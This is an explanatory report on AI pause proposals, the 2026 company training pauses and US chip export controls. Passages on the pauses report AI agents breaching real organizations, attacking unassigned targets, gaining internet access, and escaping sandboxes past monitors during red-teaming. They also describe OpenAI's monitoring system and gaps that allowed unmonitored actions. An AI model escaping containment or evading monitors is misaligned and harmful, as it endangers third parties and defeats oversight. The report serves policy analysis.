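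Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch where they work. He guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He lists 28 possible measures, including sting operations, resident auditors and AI systems that check a company's code for banned research. For covert projects, he puts the most trust in traditional intelligence work and whistleblowers. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US financial regulator's program, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties the regulator collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

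All of this becomes less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves. A government can question a scientist or offer her asylum, but a model is easy to copy and has no colleagues who might report it. A covert project would then need only chips and a capable model. Delay therefore makes the same treaty harder to verify. Scher remains unsure how well countries could verify a ban on research.

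### Nonproliferation and enforcement within the treaty

The treaty would itself depend on nonproliferation. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Scher would also keep the weights of models that can do AI research from spreading, along with the algorithms and data that leading companies hold today. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans that involve some kind of halt, including *Superintelligence Strategy*, and found that most need strong protection for weights and limits on open release. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running models whose weights anyone can already download, and bans only large-scale further training of them.

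A government that chose a pause would still have to build most of the controls that Hendrycks and his co-authors want. Registering chips to keep them from terrorists would also make a later pause much easier to verify.

Enforcement looks weakest against the two leading members, the United States and China, where it matters most. If the Executive Council orders a surprise inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. But the Council can order one only by consensus, so either power could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The draft partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence operations and by letting any member act on credible evidence of a violation. Sanctions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage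 a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, but it would have to publicly explain why. Other members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack.

This is close to the threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, with legal rules added. The rules might prevent some misunderstandings, but the United States or China seems very unlikely to accept a strike on its own soil just because it had signed a treaty. Either could also withdraw from the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and help the others make sure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A country that withdraws to build superintelligence has an obvious reason not to help.

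MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and then warn each other of major training runs. They would test verification methods together before agreeing to binding limits.

### What the companies did without a treaty

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new position follows the same reasoning as the treaty, that stopping achieves little while others continue.

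Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless paused part of their work within months. Most of the training that stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it does well.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be "Critical" for cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour, not the safeguards |
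| Anthropic, August | Came after its models breached three organizations during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | METR and Redwood reported weaknesses but had not verified the repairs |

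OpenAI's two-week summer pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August according to *Path to Astra*. Separately, OpenAI stopped research workloads in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI said in August that many Astra workloads would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

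OpenAI used the pause to change how it supervises its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the supervised models' computation, and the wider security work has delayed frontier research. Both are real disadvantages for a company in a race, which is a reason to take the pause seriously.

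Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. It had disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The pause shows that a company can stop risky work without a standing promise to do so. A promise would matter more if stopping put the company months behind. Anthropic went without some training environments for a few weeks, so its pause did not test this.

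OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed training, this time without internet access. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (sealed test environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other companies.

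Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

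All three pauses were for repairs after a containment failure, and in each case the company involved decided what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI says its summer pause did not halt all research. Under the MIRI draft, a frontier run above 10²⁴ FLOP could not have resumed after 11 days or after 11 months. The episodes are good evidence that a developer can stop quickly and use the time well, but they provide very little evidence about whether several developers would stay stopped for years.

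### Objections to a longer pause

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate in September 2023 about whether to pause AI. Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would move development to less careful countries and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) worried in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause might never end.

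The MIRI researchers largely agree with the objection about other countries, which is why they want a treaty. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain only months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. They propose denying chips to countries that stay outside the treaty. This could work well while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, but it would become less reliable if one of those countries learned to make its own. The 2026 pauses were much too short to show whether work would move abroad.

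A pause that stops only training risks a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Suppose governments banned large training runs for those two years while chip production and research continued, and training methods became three times as efficient each year. A developer with the same share of the chips could then start with ten times the hardware and nine times the efficiency. Its first run would be equivalent to one 90 times as large as its runs before the ban, and nobody could have studied the models in between.

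The treaty's restrictions on research would remove much of the ninefold gain, and the Executive Council could limit chip production to reduce the rest. Barnett and colleagues also consider a plan to stop producing new AI chips everywhere, which rival states could check quite easily. Under either plan, governments could end the pause by raising the limits in small steps. The objection is therefore strong against a simple ban on training and much weaker against the MIRI draft, though a pause has to be this intrusive to avoid the jump.

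Another criticism is that society should rely on adaptation, as Toner proposes for misuse, instead of a halt. Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt these will be enough. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and name biological weapons as a possible example. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people could recover from the likely failures, and the MIRI researchers' position relies heavily on their belief that alignment is hard.

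Scher and colleagues say that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work. They also mention strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and an internationally monitored development project. Governments might add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical stability. It would be hard to tell when these conditions had been met. Someone who believes alignment is easy could conclude that the main reason for the halt had gone, while the other conditions kept it in force. Changing the treaty also requires consensus in the Executive Council, so either power could block an official end to the halt.

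Scher and colleagues accept the risk of a long halt because they think a short one, of perhaps five years, might not be enough. The right to leave after 12 months makes a permanent halt unlikely, at least for the great powers. A government that believed it could build superintelligence safely, or feared a rival was already building it in secret, would have a strong reason to leave. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to face that choice, and they admit that they cannot predict how well the treaty would hold.

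## How advocacy moved between pauses, export controls and security, 2023 to 2026

Arguments about national security became much more prominent in AI safety advocacy between 2023 and 2025, but its leaders did not simply give up on a pause and settle for export controls and security. The best-known advocates of export controls had not asked for a pause in 2023, and the groups that had asked for one kept asking after they failed to get it.

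Readers can check how advocacy moved between 2023 and 2026 in six documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and later organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety promoted the plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

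| Date | Who asked | Main demand | Limit on the frontier? | Limit on diffusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models above GPT-4 | Yes | Some tracking of computing power and leaked models |
| January 2025 | Amodei | "Well-enforced export controls" on chips for China | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | "deterrence, nonproliferation, and competition" | Mainly through the threat of sabotage | Yes |
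| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Yes | No |
| July 2026 | Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | Not yet, only the means to impose one | No |
| September 2026 | Amodei | "We must slow the pace" of improvement | Yes, but no halt | Yes |

### The groups that kept asking for a halt

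The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, the most famous demand for a pause, asked every AI laboratory to halt frontier development for six months. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for oversight of large pools of computing power and for watermarks to help trace leaked models, measures that nonproliferation advocates later wanted too.

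In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a longer but narrower restriction than the 2023 letter had. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. It covers only systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A company could train several more generations of models before reaching that point, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation.

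Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of publication. Its website later showed 134,015, about four times the 31,810 for the 2023 letter. Signing takes almost no time, and some signatures came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so the totals are better evidence of wide appeal than of effort or influence.

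The activist group PauseAI has protested since May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. At the British government's AI summit that November, PauseAI criticised the countries' joint declaration as insufficient and called for binding international treaties. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described protesters who still wanted a pause, but asked company heads to promise to pause if everyone else did too. That condition makes the promise easier to give than the one in the 2023 letter.

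MIRI did not soften its position either. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in *Time* in March 2023 that a six-month moratorium was too short and that it should be worldwide and indefinite. The draft treaty of November 2025 put that position into legal articles, including chip controls, so supporting such controls does not show that someone has given up on a pause.

### Chips and national security in 2025

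Amodei published his export-control essay in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips but considered it uncertain whether China would. If China did, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time.

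Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, asked Amodei that February how this fitted with years of warnings about a race. Amodei replied that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. If it were level with China, any delay would put China in front. On this account, export controls make it possible to slow down without losing the lead.

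The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A lead over China gives safety researchers more time only if American companies agree to use it that way. Those companies also compete with each other, and export controls don't ease that pressure. Amodei answered that one law could bind all the Western companies, whereas no similar authority governs both the United States and China. That is a good reason to expect more from domestic law than from a treaty, but Congress had not passed the law he was relying on.

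He offered little to people who wanted a pause, telling ChinaTalk that their "number one task" should be to find evidence of danger strong enough to persuade two rival governments. He also said that he had long wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and was only now discussing it in public. If so, the January essay marked a change in what he would argue publicly more than a change in his beliefs.

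The Center for AI Safety is a better example of a shift. In 2023, it organised a statement acknowledging the risk of human extinction from AI, which did not call for a pause or any other particular policy. Two years later, Varun Krovi, who runs its Action Fund, was urging policymakers to adopt deterrence, nonproliferation and competition as "the boldest, smartest, and most implementable approach yet to national security". Its emphasis had moved from extinction to security.

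### The return of calls to slow down

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

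The employees' open letter asked for the ability to slow AI development later, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. This was milder than some coverage implied. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that staff had urged the government to slow development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found wide disagreement even among signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that companies must coordinate to slow down in order "to survive".

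Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

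He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it does not address the rest of the Future of Life Institute's letter. Governments could have used the time to set up regulators, auditors and liability rules, none of which required a stronger model.

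Amodei's plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify.

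The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", yet proposed laws that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The same essay supports talks with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei thus wants to restrain both frontier development and the spread of AI capabilities, as do the MIRI researchers.

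It is unclear whether governments will agree. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the September essay but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The executives' support was also weaker than it appeared. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators, the first step of the plan, while Musk posted only that "Dario is right".

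Some people who favour restraint were unimpressed too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. He also thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence.

### Why the emphasis changed

Direct evidence supports political feasibility as an explanation. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency laws and export controls had not been enough, but had seemed to be all that was possible. Governments had lost interest in risk. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts the 2023 summit in Britain and the 2024 summit in Seoul, which focused on safety, with the 2025 summit in Paris, which focused on economic opportunity. Krovi's use of the word "implementable" suggests that the Center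 for AI Safety also took feasibility into account. Feasibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute responded to the same political climate by asking for a prohibition.

Competition with China also mattered. Amodei gives it as his reason for wanting chip controls, and Anthropic repeated it in a 2026 paper that urged the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. But concern about China predates the pause letter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about misuse became a worry about China in particular. The United States imposed its first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, five months before the letter, so the two campaigns overlapped from the start. They also drew on different people. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* observes that protectionists and China hawks support the controls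 for their own reasons.

There is much less evidence that anyone turned to export controls because alignment had begun to look easy. Hendrycks and his co-authors still listed loss of control as a threat. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the arguments for catastrophic danger were good enough to worry him but nowhere near good enough to make two superpowers stop. His claim was about what would convince governments, and it leaves open how hard alignment is. When his assessment of the danger changed in 2026, he moved towards restraint at the frontier. Easy alignment may be the best theoretical reason to prefer nonproliferation to a pause, but it does not seem to be why these advocates chose it.

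Toner suspects that some nonproliferation advocates cite misuse as a "fig leaf" for their concern about an AI takeover, because they worry that talk of takeover sounds "wacky" and that stopping hackers and bioterrorists sounds "more respectable". She bases this on conversations in which people who had argued publicly about misuse turned out to be at least as worried about takeover. She doesn't name them, and says that Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to mean what they wrote.

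Advocates choose their words with an audience in mind. Zvi praises the employees' letter partly because it doesn't spell out the full danger, which let more people sign. But the letter is openly about losing control of AI systems, so it supports only the general point that campaigners tone down their fears, not Toner's more specific suspicion. Toner also thinks the tactic backfires, because listeners conclude that the advocates want permanent, invasive controls on everyone.

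### The charge of commercial self-interest

Export controls hinder DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic, and critics have inferred that Anthropic supports the controls out of commercial interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies used the story of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. After Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused him of seeking "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports. Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share sale, which added to the suspicion. Alberto mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for the sale, though he accepts Amodei's worries as sincere.

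Companies in the industry have different interests in export controls. Nvidia and other chip companies lose customers when the government restricts exports, a cost that Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) emphasises. Nvidia also argues, as Schneider put it to Amodei on ChinaTalk, that every lost sale helps its Chinese competitor Huawei. Anthropic buys chips and does not sell them to China, so it gives up little by supporting the controls. Its *Securing America’s Compute Advantage* (2025) asked the government to strengthen the Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports by country, and other companies would have borne most of the cost.

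Amodei replied in January 2025 that export controls are "not a way to duck the competition", because American companies still have to build better models. He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. This responds to the charge of bad motives, but Anthropic would still profit from a weaker rival. His support for rules on his own company is more persuasive, because a firm that wanted only protection from foreign competitors would have no reason to invite outside evaluators into its offices or ask Congress for speed limits.

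Even those rules could benefit a company that is already ahead. If every developer slows down together, the leader keeps its place, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His November essay also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot readily check that claim, and the company had weakened its own promise to pause nine months before the essay.

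A policy can be right even if its supporters profit from it, so the charge of self-interest is a reason to look for support from people who do not profit. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI sell no AI models, and both want governments to track much more closely who owns advanced chips.

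## US chip controls from 2022 to the remote-access rule of November 2026

Advanced chips are probably the easiest part of AI for a government to control. People can send training methods and model weights electronically, but chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered, and few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. His case for governing AI through chips assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power. He accepts that it would be much weaker if training methods became far more efficient, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

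### How a licence requirement works

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It publishes a list of items, defined by technical performance, and a set of destinations and buyers. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to one of those destinations or buyers must first apply for a licence.

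BIS also announces in advance how it will judge applications. It will almost certainly reject an application under a presumption of denial and will approve most under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the risks of each sale. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the list.

The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, covering shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. It also covers chips that have never been in the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this is done through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made item if its makers used certain American designs, software or equipment. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so without this rule the controls would miss most of the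 chips that matter.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989.5 trillion individual operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

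### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted trade in advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip limits originally covered processors that combined high performance with fast connections to other processors, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections.

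In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the test. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the new limits. The strictest category now includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's rating. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP relative to chip size) of at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from getting round the limit by using more, smaller chips.

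The 2023 rule also covered more places and buyers. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes a presumption of denial for China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, and a presumption of approval for most of the other countries that the rule brought under control. Companies headquartered in an embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there, needed a licence wherever they operated, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to work at full speed, to the controls and put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist, the Entity List.

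BIS justified these controls mainly by citing China's military modernisation. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a broader aim, closer to the nonproliferation that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed two months later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises that aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

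The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States' closest allies could buy with few restrictions, and embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Most countries were in the middle tier, which limited the quantity they could buy. A small customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

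The rule also placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Open weights were exempt, so the rule would have stopped a company from sending its best model to a data centre in a restricted country, but not from posting the same model on the internet. As training methods improved, the threshold would also have become a less reliable measure of danger, like the training limits in MIRI's draft treaty.

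Companies never had to comply with most of it. The main requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it considered too burdensome for companies and damaging to relations with the middle-tier countries. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

### The H20 and H200

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370, low enough to escape the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, and in July it said it would grant them. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

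The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, went through a similar cycle. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their memory bandwidth was also below a set limit. The TPP limit left room for the H200 and for AMD's MI325X, rated at 20,919, but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Sellers had to meet several conditions:

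- Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample of the chips before they left the country.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The US government also charged a 25% tariff, which it could collect because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips arrived. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was approving imports one case at a time.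 Each buyer was thought to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

For much of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200s out of China. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* adds that the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and that the administration had never agreed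 to Blackwell sales.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Many people in the industry called this the "cloud loophole". Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* discusses a bill that would close it by giving BIS power over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it had not become law when BIS acted.

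BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It came into force on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review (2026).

The central provision covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. As in the 2023 rule, a company counts as being from a listed country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is located there. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing its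 chips among several buildings.

To show that it did not know about such customers, a seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. This puts much of the enforcement work on Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies, which have far more staff than BIS and a strong reason to keep their export privileges.

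Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the control also applies to existing data centres, which must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if they are above the limit. A data centre would also need a licence if it took on Chinese customers later, or if it served a non-Chinese company training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The only general exemption is for systems that do nothing but rank or recommend commercial content and products. Under it, a Chinese video app could rent chips to choose which clips to show, but not to generate them.

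The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

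Finally, the rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, without replacing that control. The government had already tried another way to restrict models in June 2026, when it ordered one developer to obtain licences for two hosted models.

The legal basis for the remote-access rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already restricted some sales of computing capacity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, on this reading, a seller has needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company would use more than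 half of a data centre's computing power. A company challenging the 2026 rule in court could cite BIS's earlier advice.

The government was also divided. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department must enforce it.

### What the threshold allows

Each H100 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it.

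| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the fairly optimistic assumption used above, 757 of them would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in under seven weeks. The limit therefore prevents frontier training at any one data centre but still permits a great deal of useful work. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, but if it linked the chips for a single large training run, they would probably count together towards the limit.

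The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently still rent a large cluster in Texas, and this rule would not require the operator to refuse. This gap may be smaller than it seems, because American authorities can investigate a data centre on their own territory much more easily than one in Malaysia.

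The threshold is also hard to reconcile with the H200 policy. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are almost 800 times the number that triggers the new control. The United States licensed their sale to Chinese companies, then made it difficult for the same companies to rent 758 H200s abroad. The limit applies to H200s too, although the rule could be defended as being mainly about Blackwell and later chips, which China cannot buy at all.

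### Rented and smuggled chips

The best evidence that the controls have restricted China's computing power is that, before the November rule, Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports. They would have had less reason to do this if they could get enough good chips at home. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

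Those shares give a rough idea of what the rule could achieve. If China lost a quarter of its computing power and training methods improved threefold a year, better methods would make up for the loss in about three months, or a little over four months if it lost a third. The effect could be larger because the rented chips include some of the newest ones and developers depend on them for their biggest training runs. It could also be smaller because BIS may grant licences and some customers will find other suppliers.

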